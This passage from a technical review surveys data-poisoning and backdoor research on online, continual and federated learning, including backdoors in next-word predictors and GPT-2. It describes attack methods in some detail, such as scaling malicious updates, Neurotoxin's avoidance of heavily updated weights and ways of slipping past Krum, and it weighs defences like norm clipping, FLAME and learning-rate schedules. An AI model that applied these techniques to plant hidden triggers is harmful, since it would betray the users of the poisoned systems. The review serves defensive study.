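where $C_{\max}$ is the largest possible cost of a single step. When the items come from a fixed, finite set, the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of items observed. But at $\gamma=0.99$, the value in the experiments, it is larger than the highest possible total cost unless $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.01. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem, though they also favour the attacker. Every item came from the same unchanging distribution, which made past data a good guide to the future. The attacker could alter every item, and the victim had no defence.

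### Where the model settles under a permanent attack

In *Attacks on Online Learners*, Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023) studied where a model ends up if the attack never stops. A "student" learns from correct labels supplied by a "teacher", but the attacker first moves each label towards a target. An action of $a=0$ leaves the label unchanged, and $a=1$ replaces it with the target. The attacker tries to minimise the student's distance from the target plus $C$ times the size of the alterations.

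For a linear student that learns from very large batches, the result is easy to derive. If the attacker keeps using the same $a$, the student settles a fraction $a$ of the way from the teacher to the target. The attacker's cost per step is then proportional to $(1-a)^2+Ca^2$, which is lowest at

$$a=\frac{1}{1+C}$$

When the target is the opposite of the correct answer, the student classifies everything correctly until it passes the halfway point to the target, after which it gets everything wrong. The halfway point is at $C=1$, so a small drop in $C$, the penalty on attacking, can take accuracy from 100% to zero. An operator who monitored only accuracy would have little warning. The transition was smoother with small batches. Accuracy also collapsed in tests on real images, including tests on larger networks in which only the last layer kept learning.

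Small batches help the attacker. At $C=1$, an attacker who looks one step ahead moves the student 75% of the way to the target when the student learns from one item at a time, 55% with batches of ten and 50% with very large batches. The attacker has to use one value of $a$ for the whole batch, so it can fit the alteration to a particular item only when that item is alone in its batch. When Margiotta and colleagues let the attacker choose a separate value for each label, it moved the student 75% of the way at any batch size.

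If the attacker can change only a fraction $\rho$ of the labels in each large batch, the student moves $1/(1+C/\rho)$ of the way to the target. With a tenth of the labels and $C=1$, that is about 9%. If the attacker also can't push labels past the target, the student moves at most $\rho$ of the way, however small $C$ is, much as honest traffic limited the centroid's shift to $v/(1-v)$.

In the study by Margiotta and colleagues, an attacker who looked one step ahead did almost as well as one who knew the whole future. The greedy attacker of Zhang and colleagues had failed, probably because the two attacks weighted the next step differently. Margiotta and colleagues tuned this weight to stand in for all the later steps, and in their linear model the theory sets it at 50 times the normal value. An attacker may therefore not need elaborate planning, as long as they give enough weight to lasting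 effects. This analysis left out defences too.

### When a filter stops the attack

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, studied how many poisoned items an attacker needs to move a linear classifier to chosen target weights. The victim uses a filter that rejects any item outside an allowed region.

The simplest filter, which rejects items whose features are too large, hardly helps because the attacker can send small items that all push the weights straight towards the target. Each item closes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining distance. If that fraction is a tenth, 44 items leave the weights less than 1% of the original distance from the target. A stricter size limit makes each step smaller but never stops the attack.

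A filter that restricts the direction of items can stop the attack completely. Each update adds a positive multiple of an allowed item to the weights, with the item's sign reversed if it belongs to the negative class. If all possible additions lie on one side of a plane and the target lies on the other, no number of updates will reach the target.

Between these extremes, the filter may allow items that point in the right direction but are the wrong size. Wang and colleagues give an example in which the attacker wants to raise a single weight from 0.5 to 1. If the attacker can choose any size, one item of size 1.6 is enough. If only items of size 10 are allowed, the attacker needs at least 8, and at size 20 at least 551, because the classifier learns very little from an item it already classifies with confidence. An item of size 2.5 raises the weight too far, to 1.058, and more items of that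 size can only raise it further.

The strongest filter Wang and colleagues tested, called Slab, draws a line between the averages of the two classes and rejects items that are too far from their own class's average along that line. It could be strict enough that no attack succeeds and still keep 70% to 80% of clean items. Limiting the full distance from the class average was less effective, and limiting the size of items was the weakest defence. Wang and colleagues also analysed a rule that lets the attacker submit items but has someone else label them. Depending on the labels, this rule can block the attack or allow a rapid one.

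These results concern the final classifier. If the classifier is used while it is still learning, the speed at which clean data repair the damage also matters. Wang and colleagues constructed two tasks in which the attacker adds one poisoned item for every ten clean ones and the victim limits only the size of each item. With a single feature, the attacker can cause errors on at most 10% of the clean items. With 10,000 features, where each clean item carries information about only one of them, the attacker can almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million clean items. Real data followed the same pattern. A breast cancer classifier with 9 features recovered quickly, while a film review classifier with 100 features and weak filters made more mistakes than there were poisoned items.

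Strict filters also rejected clean items and slowed learning. The lowest error rates mostly came from filters that kept 70% or 90% of the clean data. Filters that used class averages relied on an initial set of clean data that the attacker could not tamper with, and they stayed fixed afterwards. If the data drifted, the operator would have to update the filter, and gradual poisoning could then shift the filter as it had shifted the centroid.

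### Measuring an attack in time

Most defences assume a limit on the number of poisoned items, and many can tolerate no more than 0.1% of the dataset. The number of items is a poor measure of effort when someone who can post one item can post a thousand, or open more accounts. In *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, Wang and Feizi (2023) proposed measuring attacks by time instead, because an attacker can't give an item a date from before the attack began. This requires a reliable date for each item, such as the day a company received it. The attacker may still choose when to post, and may even block a genuine item and repost it later.

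They define an attack's earliness as how long before the end of data collection it began, and its duration as the time from the first poisoned item to the last. Both measures count the first and last periods in full. If collection ends in December and the poisoned items are dated March to May of that year, the attack has an earliness of ten months and a duration of three.

Temporal aggregation is a defence that trains a new model each month on that month's data alone and lets the latest 24 models vote. An attack that began in the last eight months can have affected only the eight newest models. Suppose that, of the other 16, 13 vote to file a headline under politics and 3 under travel. Even if all eight affected models vote for travel, politics wins by 13 to 11, however many poisoned items the attacker added in those eight months.

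Each model can also train on several months of data, but then a short attack reaches more models. An attack lasting $\tau$ months can affect $\tau+n-1$ models if each trains on $n$ months. A six-month attack can affect 6 models when each uses one month of data, and 17 when each uses twelve.

Wang and Feizi tested the defence on 191,939 news headlines from 2012 to 2017, which had to be sorted into 41 categories. With 24 models, each trained on one month of data, the defence guaranteed correct predictions for what they call a sizable share of the test headlines, against attacks that began as much as 8 to 11 months earlier or lasted as long as 6 to 9 months. Even without an attack, a single model trained on the latest month got only 54% of headlines right, so for many headlines there was no correct prediction to protect.

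Temporal aggregation removes poison slowly. A poisoned month stays in one of the voting models for two years, and is harmless only while the other models outvote that one. Even when all 24 models agree, the guarantee can't cover an attack longer than 12 months, which could affect more than half of them.

### A game between attacker and defender

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, asked which attacks a defender can survive in the long run. In their model, tasks arrive one at a time and the learner can't go back to earlier data. On task $t$, it chooses the weights $w$ that minimise

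$$L_t(w)+\tfrac12\,(w-w_{t-1})^{\top}H_t\,(w-w_{t-1})$$

The first term is the loss on the new data. The second penalises moving away from the previous weights $w_{t-1}$, and the matrix $H_t$ sets the penalty's strength in each direction. Penalties like this are a common way to reduce catastrophic forgetting. The attacker knows the current weights and data, and alters the data to make the model perform as badly as possible on all tasks so far. The defender chooses $H_t$ to limit the damage.

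Hu and Duan classify attacks in three ways. An attack is frequent if it poisons a fixed proportion of the tasks, and infrequent if the number of poisoned tasks stays fixed however long learning continues. An attack is unbounded if the budget for altering one task grows at least in proportion to the total number of tasks, $T$. It is shifted if the alterations push the data in a consistent direction, and non-shifted if they average out to zero.

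| Tasks poisoned | Budget per task | Alterations | Can the defender guarantee that the error shrinks to zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed proportion | Bounded | Shifted | No |
| Fixed proportion | Unbounded | Shifted or non-shifted | No |
| Fixed number | Unbounded | Shifted or non-shifted | Yes, by rejecting suspicious updates |
| Fixed proportion | Bounded | Non-shifted | Yes, and faster with a well-chosen penalty |

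The impossibility proof uses a learner that estimates a single number. Each task supplies one noisy reading, and the learner keeps a fraction $c_t$ of its old estimate and takes the rest from the reading. Now the attacker adds the same amount $\Delta$ to every reading. If the initial error is $e_0$, the expected error after $T$ tasks is

$$\Delta+c_1c_2\cdots c_T\,(e_0-\Delta)$$

If the product of the $c_t$ shrinks to zero, the effect of the learner's starting point fades away and the error settles at $\Delta$. Otherwise, part of the initial error remains forever, even without an attacker. So the attack works with a bounded budget.

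An attacker who adds random noise with an average of zero has to keep increasing its variance to stop the defender's error from shrinking as tasks accumulate. The defender's best response is to weight all the readings equally, which leaves an expected squared error of at least $M/T$ after $T$ tasks if the noise has variance $M$. With $M$ fixed at 100, this minimum falls from 1 after 100 tasks to 0.01 after 10,000. If $M$ instead grows from 100 in proportion to $T$, the minimum stays at 1.

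The theorem shows only that there are problems on which every choice of penalty fails. Hu and Duan state it for attacks on a fixed proportion of tasks, but the attacker in their proof poisons all of them. If every reading is off by the same amount, no method can recover the truth from the readings alone. The proof doesn't cover an attacker who poisons only a tenth of the tasks, which would leave the defender many clean ones for comparison. Failing to reach zero error may also be tolerable if $\Delta$ is small.

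When the attacker can poison only a few tasks, but as heavily as they like, the defender can look for unusually large updates. A large update is ambiguous, though, because it may come from a poisoned task pushing the model off course or a clean task pulling it back. Hu and Duan's detector compares the last two updates in a way that cancels the influence of everything before them. If the resulting score is too high, the learner undoes both updates. With $K$ poisoned tasks out of $T$, the error is then at most proportional to $K^2/T$, so twice as many poisoned tasks require four times as many tasks in total for the same guarantee. The proof assumes that the model is linear, that its correct weights never change, that the attacker alters only labels, and that tasks carrying information about each weight keep arriving.

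Rejecting updates doesn't help when the attacker can poison every task, because the learner would have to reject them all. If the poison is bounded and averages out to zero, the defender can instead increase the penalty in the directions where poison moves the weights most. The standard penalty also brings the error down to zero, but a single sensitive direction can make the error fall slowly. Hu and Duan prove the improvement in the special case where the data of all tasks vary along the same axes and the same directions need protection throughout.

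The tests of both defences used photographs, split into 100 tasks of 500 images each. The detector caught all ten tasks that had been poisoned with a large, constant shift. On one of the two image sets, accuracy stayed close to that of an unattacked model. Replay from a store of clean examples withstood these occasional attacks better than an ordinary penalty did. Replay did worse when the attacker could add noise to every task, and the adjusted penalty worked best in that case.

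The occasional attacks were easy to detect because each applied the same large shift. In the tests, the detector raised an alarm when its score was more than 2.5 times the average of the previous five scores. Hu and Duan didn't test an attacker who increases the poison slowly, which might raise that average too, as in the boiling frog attack.

### The price of coming back

Hu and Duan's attacker can return to a fixed proportion of tasks without penalty, but a real attacker risks detection each time. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a backdoor starts at 100% success, loses a tenth of its current success at each clean update, and has to stay above 50%. Its success is $0.9^6=53\%$ after six clean updates and would be 48% after seven, so the attacker must return every six updates, or 10 times over 60 updates. If each return carries an independent 5% chance of detection, the chance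 of never being caught is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. The table shows how this depends on the rate at which the backdoor fades.

| Success lost at each clean update | Updates between returns | Returns in 60 updates | Chance of never being caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13 | 4 | 81% |
| 10% | 6 | 10 | 60% |
| 20% | 3 | 20 | 36% |

Over 600 updates, the attacker in the middle row would have to return 100 times and would have less than a 1% chance of escaping detection. A defender can therefore make a long campaign much riskier by making backdoors fade faster, even if each check still misses 95% of returns. If a backdoor fades slowly enough, the attacker doesn't need to return at all, and attackers in federated learning have tried to build backdoors that keep working after they leave.

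## Backdoors that outlast the attacker in federated learning, 2018 to 2026

In 2018, researchers studying distributed training mostly assumed that malicious participants wanted to stop the model from learning. An attacker who plants a backdoor wants the model to learn its main task well, because a model that doesn't work is unlikely to be deployed.

Federated learning gives this attacker unusually direct access to the weights. In each round, the server sends the current model to a random selection of participants, for example ten phones out of a thousand. Each participant trains the model on its own data and sends back the changes in the weights, which the server then averages. Google improves the word suggestions on its phone keyboard this way. The data never leave the phones, so the server can't inspect them. With secure aggregation, a cryptographic method, the server has access to only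 the total of the changes, not each participant's. But the attacker can't choose when the server selects it, so it may take part in one round and then wait through hundreds of others.

### One round is enough to get in

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, asked what an attacker could achieve in a single round. Simply training on poisoned data does very little, because averaging dilutes the result. If $G$ is the current model and $L_i$ the model that participant $i$ sends back, the server computes

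$$G_{\text{new}}=G+\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i (L_i-G)$$

where $n$ is the total number of participants and $\eta$ the server's learning rate. With 100 participants and $\eta=1$, each change counts for a hundredth of its size. The attacker therefore trains a backdoored model and multiplies its change by 100 before sending it. Once the model has nearly converged, the honest changes roughly cancel out, and the new shared model is almost exactly the attacker's.

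The attack worked on a photo classifier and on a next-word predictor trained on posts by 83,293 Reddit users. Backdoor success rose to almost 100% after the attacker's one round and then gradually declined, while accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed the same. In the photo classifier, success fell soon after the attack and then rose again without further action by the attacker. Bagdasaryan and colleagues attribute this to the attacker's small training steps, which produced a backdoored model very close to the current one. Updates from honest participants moved the weights away from that model, but later training tended to produce another model that also contained the backdoor.

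Some backdoors lasted longer than others. One made the classifier label cars as birds if there was a striped wall behind them, and it worked better than one triggered by green cars. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest that green cars are closer to the honest participants' pictures, so those participants' updates overwrite the backdoor sooner. Similarly, backdoors in the next-word predictor disappeared sooner if the trigger was a common phrase. In that model, 94% of the weights belong to embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual words. Participants change only the embeddings of words in their own posts, so the weights for a rare phrase can stay as the attacker left them for a long time.

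The attacker had an advantage in this experiment because no honest participant had pictures with the backdoor feature. If honest participants have similar pictures, the attack still works but fades faster.

Backdoors planted near convergence lasted much longer than those planted in the first rounds. In early rounds, honest participants' updates all trained the model on the same basic patterns and quickly overwrote the backdoor. Near convergence, the honest updates mostly cancelled out. This fits the first-order rule, in which a small clean gradient overwrites little. Most later studies also attacked models that had already trained for a long time, which favours persistence.

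Multiplying an update by 100 makes it conspicuously large. According to Dai and Li, norm clipping, which shrinks any update above a set length, is especially effective against this attack. An attacker limited to updates of normal size needs many rounds to plant a backdoor, and wants it to survive after those rounds end.

### Using the weights that others leave alone

*Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) explains why backdoors decay by considering one that depends on a single weight the attacker has raised. If the model's ordinary task also uses that weight, some honest participant will probably lower it again sooner or later. But a small number of weights accounts for most of the magnitude of honest updates. Neurotoxin uses the server's latest update to estimate which weights honest participants will change most, and keeps the backdoor out of them. Some attacks on continual learning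 similarly target neurons that stay stable from task to task.

The main test used a next-word predictor trained across 8,000 simulated devices, ten of which took part in each round. The attacker controlled one of the ten for 40 rounds and then left. An ordinary backdoor then stayed above 50% success for 11 rounds, and one planted with Neurotoxin did so for 67. Neurotoxin also raised the lifespan from 17 to 70 rounds with a second set of trigger phrases and from 18 to 54 with a third. Zhang and colleagues report that backdoors lasted two to five times as long with Neurotoxin in most cases across language and image tasks. The server used norm clipping throughout, with the tightest limit that didn't impair training.

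Neurotoxin helped less when the ordinary attack was already durable. After 100 rounds of poisoning, the backdoor for one set of phrases lasted 159 rounds without Neurotoxin and 173 with it. Avoiding too many weights made the backdoor less durable. It lasted 6 rounds when the attacker avoided almost half of the weights, compared with 44 when the attacker used them all.

Two further results support this explanation. In an image test, Neurotoxin reduced the highest curvature of the attack's loss from 899 to 210, which makes the backdoor less sensitive to later changes in the weights, and the backdoor's lifespan rose from 116 to 405 rounds. Weak differential privacy, a defence in which the server adds a little random noise to every weight, cut the ordinary backdoor's lifespan from 17 rounds to 13 and Neurotoxin's from 70 to 41. Zhang and colleagues point out that the noise also reaches the weights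 Neurotoxin relies on, which honest participants rarely change, so the defence weakens Neurotoxin more.

Sparsification weakened Neurotoxin but did not stop it, although it should be an even more direct defense. The server applies only the largest changes in the combined update, which should exclude the changes that Neurotoxin makes. The attack may have survived because the attacker's prediction of which weights would change most was imperfect.

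The attacker in these tests was present more often than a real one might be. Someone who controls 1% of the 8,000 devices would take part in about one round in ten, so 40 appearances would take around 420 rounds, and the backdoor would fade between them. When Zhang and colleagues had the attacker join every second round, the lifespan of Neurotoxin's backdoor dropped from 70 rounds to 51. In another test, the attacker controlled one device in a hundred and took part for 150 rounds. The backdoor lasted 154 rounds with Neurotoxin and 56 without it.

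The explanation works less well for larger networks. In GPT-2, a language model with about 120 million weights, Zhang and colleagues found backdoors easy to plant and hard to erase, and Neurotoxin added little. *SDBA* (Choe, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports lifespans in GPT-2 of 355 rounds for an ordinary backdoor, 391 for Neurotoxin, and 565 for its own attack, which confines the backdoor to one type of layer. (The paper's formula counts from the start of the 30-round attack, so these figures may be 30 rounds too high.) In GPT-2, the *SDBA* attack worked best when it didn't try to avoid the busiest weights. In a smaller, older kind of network, avoiding them helped in one layer and shortened the lifespan in another. Choe and colleagues suggest that a network as large as GPT-2 has so many weights that honest updates don't easily overwrite a backdoor.

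*FedSurrogate*, a 2026 paper on defences, still attributes Neurotoxin's durability to its use of rarely changed weights. That seems broadly right for small networks, but a backdoor in a large network may last even if the attacker does not target such weights.

### Separating the backdoor from similar pictures

Dai and Li's attack, Chameleon, aims to make a backdoor last longer by exploiting how training images affect it. As the first section described, clean images that resemble the poisoned ones wear a backdoor away, while images with the attacker's chosen label help preserve it. Chameleon weakens the first effect and strengthens the second.

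The attacker trains in two stages. The first uses contrastive learning, which trains the network to represent pictures with the same label close together and pictures with different labels far apart. Because the attacker has labelled the poisoned pictures of cars as birds, the network learns to represent them more like birds and less like other cars. In the second stage, the attacker freezes the layers that produce these representations and trains only the final layer, which assigns the labels.

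In the test with striped walls, the attacker controlled one of the ten participants in each round for 230 rounds. The backdoor lasted 1,106 rounds after the attacker left, compared with at most 283 for three earlier attacks. A backdoor for cars with racing stripes lasted 264 rounds, compared with at most 70 for the earlier attacks. Dai and Li attribute the shorter duration to the racing stripes' varying colour and position, which gave the network a less consistent pattern to learn.

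On an image dataset with 100 classes, Chameleon's backdoor lasted 661 rounds, compared with 133 for an ordinary attack. Neurotoxin's lasted only 112 rounds, so avoiding the most heavily updated weights didn't help on this dataset.

These lifespans also depend heavily on how varied the honest data are. Researchers usually divide a dataset among simulated participants at random, and a parameter called $\alpha$ controls how evenly each category is spread. A lower $\alpha$ gives participants more unequal data. Dai and Li repeated the 100-category test at three levels:

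| $\alpha$ | Chameleon, rounds above 50% success | Neurotoxin, rounds above 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 661 | 112 |
| 0.5 | 261 | 230 |
| 0.2 | 393 | 214 |

Chameleon lasted almost six times as long as Neurotoxin at $\alpha = 0.9$ but only 13% longer at $\alpha = 0.5$. Neither attack's lifespan rises or falls steadily with $\alpha$, so some of the variation may be chance. Either way, a result from one division of the data is weak evidence about a system whose users differ in some other way.

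### What the server can do

All of those Chameleon tests used norm clipping. Adding noise shortened the backdoor's lifespan from 661 rounds to 150, while adding FLAME shortened it to 102 and adding Krum to 72.

Krum compares the models that participants submit and adopts the one closest to its neighbours. Multi-Krum averages several such models. FLAME groups similar updates to find outliers, then clips the rest and adds noise. These defences rely on malicious updates looking unusual, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already shown in 2018 how to exploit that. Honest updates scatter widely, so an attacker who submits several backdoored models close to the current one can make them look the most typical. Krum then adopts one of them whole, so the attacker does not need to scale it up.

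Later tests give conflicting results on which defences work. Choe and colleagues, and Dai and Li, measured how long Neurotoxin backdoors lasted under several defences. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the attack's success rate in *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*. The benchmark *BackDFL* (2026) reports both success and durability with 15% of participants malicious.

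| Defence against Neurotoxin | Dai and Li, rounds above 50% | Choe and colleagues, rounds above 50% | Wang and colleagues, success | *BackDFL*, success and durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | 112 | 61 | 10% | Up to 84%, maximum durability |
| Krum or Multi-Krum | 53 | 49 | 95% | About 16–21%, zero durability |
| FLAME | 30 | 55 | 95% | About 16–21%, zero durability |

Norm clipping stopped Neurotoxin completely in one study but was the least effective defense in another, while Krum and FLAME did better in the second study than in the first. The studies used different data and different shares of malicious participants. Wang and colleagues found that Krum worked better when all participants had similar data, because malicious updates then stand out more. They may also have tested a different attack. They describe their version of Neurotoxin as updating only the top 5% of weights,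 whereas the original avoids the weights that change most. Their description may just be loosely worded, but if their code matches it, their Neurotoxin results are not comparable with the others.

Combining defences helped in experiments by Choe and colleagues. When they used norm clipping and Multi-Krum together, the Neurotoxin attack had a lifespan of zero, and their own attack lasted 13 rounds, compared with 107 under norm clipping alone.

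The stricter defences are harder to use in practice. Krum and FLAME compare individual updates, which secure aggregation hides from the server, and Zhang and colleagues say that deployed systems don't use such detection methods for this reason. Comparing updates also takes so much computation that Choe and colleagues left Multi-Krum and FLAME out of their GPT-2 tests. Some systems have no central server, and participants average their models with one another. According to *BackDFL*, even Multi-Krum and FLAME only partly blocked the attack in that setting, and adding noise failed almost completely.

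In most of these tests, the defence also stayed the same while the attacker adapted to it. The attack by Choe and colleagues, for example, adjusts each update to exactly the length that norm clipping allows. An attacker would find it harder to prepare for a server that changed its rules from round to round.

### A backdoor reported to last over 1,000 rounds

Wang and colleagues also designed an attack in which the attacker keeps redesigning the trigger as the shared model changes, whereas most attackers keep the same one. The attacker chooses each new trigger to make the model's output with it differ as much as possible from the output without it. This is meant to make the backdoor a separate task that honest training doesn't interfere with.

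To test durability, they let malicious participants poison a photo classifier protected by FLAME over 400 rounds, then removed those participants. They report that backdoor success stayed high and stable "for over 1000 communication rounds", while the success of Neurotoxin and a simpler attack gradually declined. It isn't clear whether the 1,000 rounds include the 400 before the attackers left. If they do, the backdoor survived for a little over 600 rounds after the attackers left.

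The paper doesn't state what share of the participants was malicious in this test. In its other experiments with a fixed group of attackers, the share ranged from 5% to 25%, and larger groups left more persistent backdoors. With ten participants per round, a 25% share would amount to about 1,000 malicious updates in 400 rounds, whereas the main Neurotoxin test used 40. It would be less surprising for a backdoor to last a long time after such heavy poisoning than after a brief intrusion.

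The honest participants' data varied, with $\alpha$ at 0.5, which makes malicious updates harder for the server to spot. Wang and colleagues don't mention whether the honest participants' learning rate fell during training. If it had dropped before the attackers left, the honest participants would have needed many more rounds to overwrite the backdoor.

Because this attack designs its trigger against a particular model, the trigger may work partly as an adversarial perturbation, a small change to the input that fools a network even if nobody has poisoned it. If so, some of the attack's success after later training doesn't come from a backdoor in the weights. Wang and colleagues argue that their trigger does more than push an input over a decision boundary, and they may be right. The most direct check would be to measure the trigger's success rate on a model trained without attackers and subtract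 it from the rate on the poisoned model, but the durability test compares the attack only with other attacks.

The attack in this study succeeded even though the attacker didn't know which defence the server used, but the server followed the same procedure throughout. Wang and colleagues also considered a detector that tracks each participant's behaviour over time, and found that the attackers had planted the backdoor before the detector flagged and excluded them. The researchers suggest keeping old versions of the model so that the server can go back and remove the attackers' influence, and say that this worked in preliminary tests.

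### Sparse and continuous attacks

An attacker who poisons only some of the rounds may also be harder to notice. *STAIN-FL* (Kaur, Murali Mohan and colleagues, 2026) compared this sparse approach with continuous poisoning in a system that detects crimes and accidents in surveillance video. Four simulated agencies trained the model together, and one malicious agency taught it to treat incidents in poorly lit footage as normal by altering weights that honest participants rarely change.

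Sparse attacks were stealthier than continuous ones in the sense that they reduced accuracy less. When the server averaged updates in the standard way, sparse attacks reduced accuracy on ordinary videos by 1.7% on average, which is within the normal variation from round to round, while continuous attacks reduced it by 7.5%. Continuous attacks were more effective, however, hiding 77% of poorly lit incidents at their peak, compared with 57% for sparse attacks. The system had no dedicated defence against backdoors, so the experiment didn't test whether sparse attacks would get past one.

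The evidence that sparse attacks last longer is weak. Kaur and colleagues report that sparse backdoors exceeded 25% success in an average of 336 rounds after the attack, compared with 301 for continuous ones. These totals include scattered rounds long after success had mostly fallen below 25%. They also report that success took an average of 120 rounds to settle below 25% for good after sparse attacks and 82 after continuous ones. That gap comes almost entirely from one of the five settings they tried, where the figures were 250 and 53. Without it, the averages are 88 and 89. With FedProx, a training method that keeps participants' models closer to the shared one, continuous attacks took slightly longer to settle than sparse ones.

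The 25% threshold is also very low. Even an unattacked detector misses some incidents, probably more of them in the dark, and the durability figures don't subtract those misses, so part of what looks like a lasting backdoor could be ordinary error. The sparse backdoors exceeded 50%, the threshold used by Zhang and colleagues and by Dai and Li, for only one to three rounds after the attack ended.

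The attacker also made up a quarter of the participants, could choose which rounds to join, and held 38% of the training videos, more than any other agency. An attacker this powerful might be realistic when a few organisations train a model together, but not when millions of phones do.

### How fast the honest participants learn

How many rounds a backdoor lasts depends on how much the honest participants change the model in each round. To first order, a clean training step with a tenth of the learning rate undoes roughly a tenth as much of the backdoor, so a backdoor that would last 50 rounds might last 500 without being any more resistant to the same amount of change in the model.

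Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, examined the published tests of A3FL, an attack that adapts its trigger to the changing model. In those tests, the honest participants' learning rate dropped sharply just as the attack began. When Lachnit and Karame repeated the tests with a constant rate, the backdoor's lifespan fell by up to 79%, and the model's ordinary accuracy fell by up to 9.7%.

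Lachnit and Karame then looked for better settings for the honest participants, including the learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes over the data. With no other defence, well-chosen settings shortened A3FL's lifespan by up to 98.6% and lowered accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. Even when the attacker could adjust their own settings in response, these choices severely limited the attacker's gains. The server normally chooses the honest participants' settings and doesn't need to inspect anyone's update for this defence, so it should be compatible with secure aggregation.

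Published backdoor lifespans measured at the end of a training run, when the learning rate is low, may be too long for systems that keep adapting. A model that has to keep up with new words or products must keep changing, and those changes tend to erase backdoors. A low learning rate can still be realistic, since an operator may well lower it once a model works.

Mistakes in the experiments' code have also distorted some results. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that runs the same tests on attacks and defences, reports that A3FL's code allowed poisoned images to contain impossible pixel values, and that fixing this made the attack much weaker. It also reports that the Neurotoxin experiments planted and tested the backdoor with the same data, so the measured success may partly reflect memorised examples.

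Studies also differ in whether all malicious participants share one set of poisoned data or each has their own. Dao and colleagues found that this choice greatly affects how well an attack works and how long it lasts, because it determines how much of the total training data is poisoned.

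## Image classifiers that learn task after task, 2020 to 2026: which backdoors fade and which stay

In the early 2020s, most researchers studying backdoors in image classifiers assumed that a model stops changing after training, so a backdoor would stay permanently. Li and colleagues asked how long a backdoor lasts if the owner keeps fine-tuning the classifier to keep up with changing images.

### Planted once, then fine-tuned

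The experiments used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR10, a set of small colour photos in ten categories. Half of each training set was used to train the original classifier, and the other half was used for 15 updates. To imitate drift, the digits were rotated by another 4° before each update and the colours of the photos were shifted a little further. Without these updates, the classifier's accuracy would have fallen from 99% to 46% on the digits and from 92% to 74% on the photos by the end, so its owner would have had good reason to fine-tune it.

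Li and colleagues tested three kinds of trigger, poisoning 10% of the images in either the original training data or the first update, and none after that. BadNets adds a small patch to the image, Blend overlays a faint pattern, and WaNet warps the image slightly. When planted in the original model, all three backdoors worked at least 99% of the time at first, then faded over successive clean updates, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed level.

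Backdoors from the original training usually outlived those planted in an update, perhaps because training from scratch spreads a backdoor more widely through the network. Backdoors with more visible triggers also lasted longer. A larger patch, a stronger overlay or a stronger warp increased survival, and WaNet, whose trigger is the hardest to see, faded soonest. An attacker therefore has to trade stealth against persistence. Backdoors also faded sooner when drift was faster.

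### Why more poison can fade sooner

Li and colleagues' theorem from the first section, which assumes bowl-shaped losses, implies that heavier poisoning should last longer. Let $\alpha$ be the poisoned share of the data, $\sigma_b$ and $\sigma_p$ the smallest curvatures of the clean and attack losses, and $G$ a limit on how steep the attack's loss is. Training on the mixture then leaves the weights at a distance of at most

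$$\frac{\alpha\,G}{\alpha\sigma_p+(1-\alpha)\sigma_b}$$

from the weights that clean data alone would have produced. Clean fine-tuning with steps that shrink in proportion to $1/t$ divides this limit by the number of steps, so the number needed to come within a distance $\varepsilon$ is

$$T=\frac{\alpha\,G}{\varepsilon\,(\alpha\sigma_p+(1-\alpha)\sigma_b)}$$

If both curvatures are 1 and $G$ is 2, then 10% poison moves the weights by at most 0.2. Coming within 0.01 of the clean solution takes 20 steps with 10% poison and 40 steps with 20% poison.

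In the experiments, backdoor survival rose with the poisoned share up to a point, then fell, eventually reaching zero for all three attacks on both datasets. Li and colleagues leave the reason open, but the first-order rule from the first section suggests one. A model trained mostly on poisoned images may fit clean images badly. The first clean update would then have a large gradient and change the weights a lot, which could erase the backdoor. Heavy poisoning also gives most of the training images the attacker's label, so the model may favour that label with or without a trigger, a bias that training on clean images would quickly correct.

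The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it limits only the distance between two sets of weights, and attack success in a deep network doesn't necessarily change in step with that distance. The theorem also covers only fine-tuning on the original kind of data, whereas the data in the experiments drifted.

### A learning rate that rises and falls

The theorem also implies that large early steps remove a backdoor faster. When Li and colleagues raised the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.5, no backdoor stayed above 50% success for even one update. But the model's accuracy also fell, to 91% on the digits and 60% on the photos after 15 updates.

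They avoided most of this damage by raising the learning rate steadily from zero to a peak of up to 0.5 within each update, then lowering it back to zero. The large steps in the middle move the weights away from the backdoor, and the small steps at the end let the model settle on the new data. With this schedule, most backdoors worked less than 50% of the time after a single update, and accuracy after 15 updates was 99% on the digits and 91% on the photos. Backdoor success rates were no higher when the attacker had poisoned two or five updates in a row. Training for 20 passes over the data instead of 5 took four times the computation and achieved much less.

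This defence takes few resources, and the owner can use it without knowing that an attack has happened. But a backdoor that still works 40% of the time counts as gone under the 50% threshold. The schedule also suits this experiment unusually well, because every update contained all ten categories. If an update contained only new categories, large steps could erase what the model had learned about the old ones as easily as the backdoor.

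A partly faded backdoor can also be harder to find. The detectors Neural Cleanse and TABOR look for a small change that would make a classifier put almost any image in the same category. An unusually small change suggests a backdoor. On freshly poisoned photo classifiers, both detectors caught all three attacks. After one clean update, Neural Cleanse caught none of them and TABOR caught only Blend. Li and colleagues tried making the detectors accept less reliable triggers, but at some settings the detectors also flagged clean models.

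### How protecting old knowledge can protect a backdoor

Ordinary fine-tuning does nothing to prevent catastrophic forgetting, which matters most when each update brings new categories. Continual-learning methods partly protect old knowledge, but *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) points out that each of the main approaches can also preserve a backdoor.

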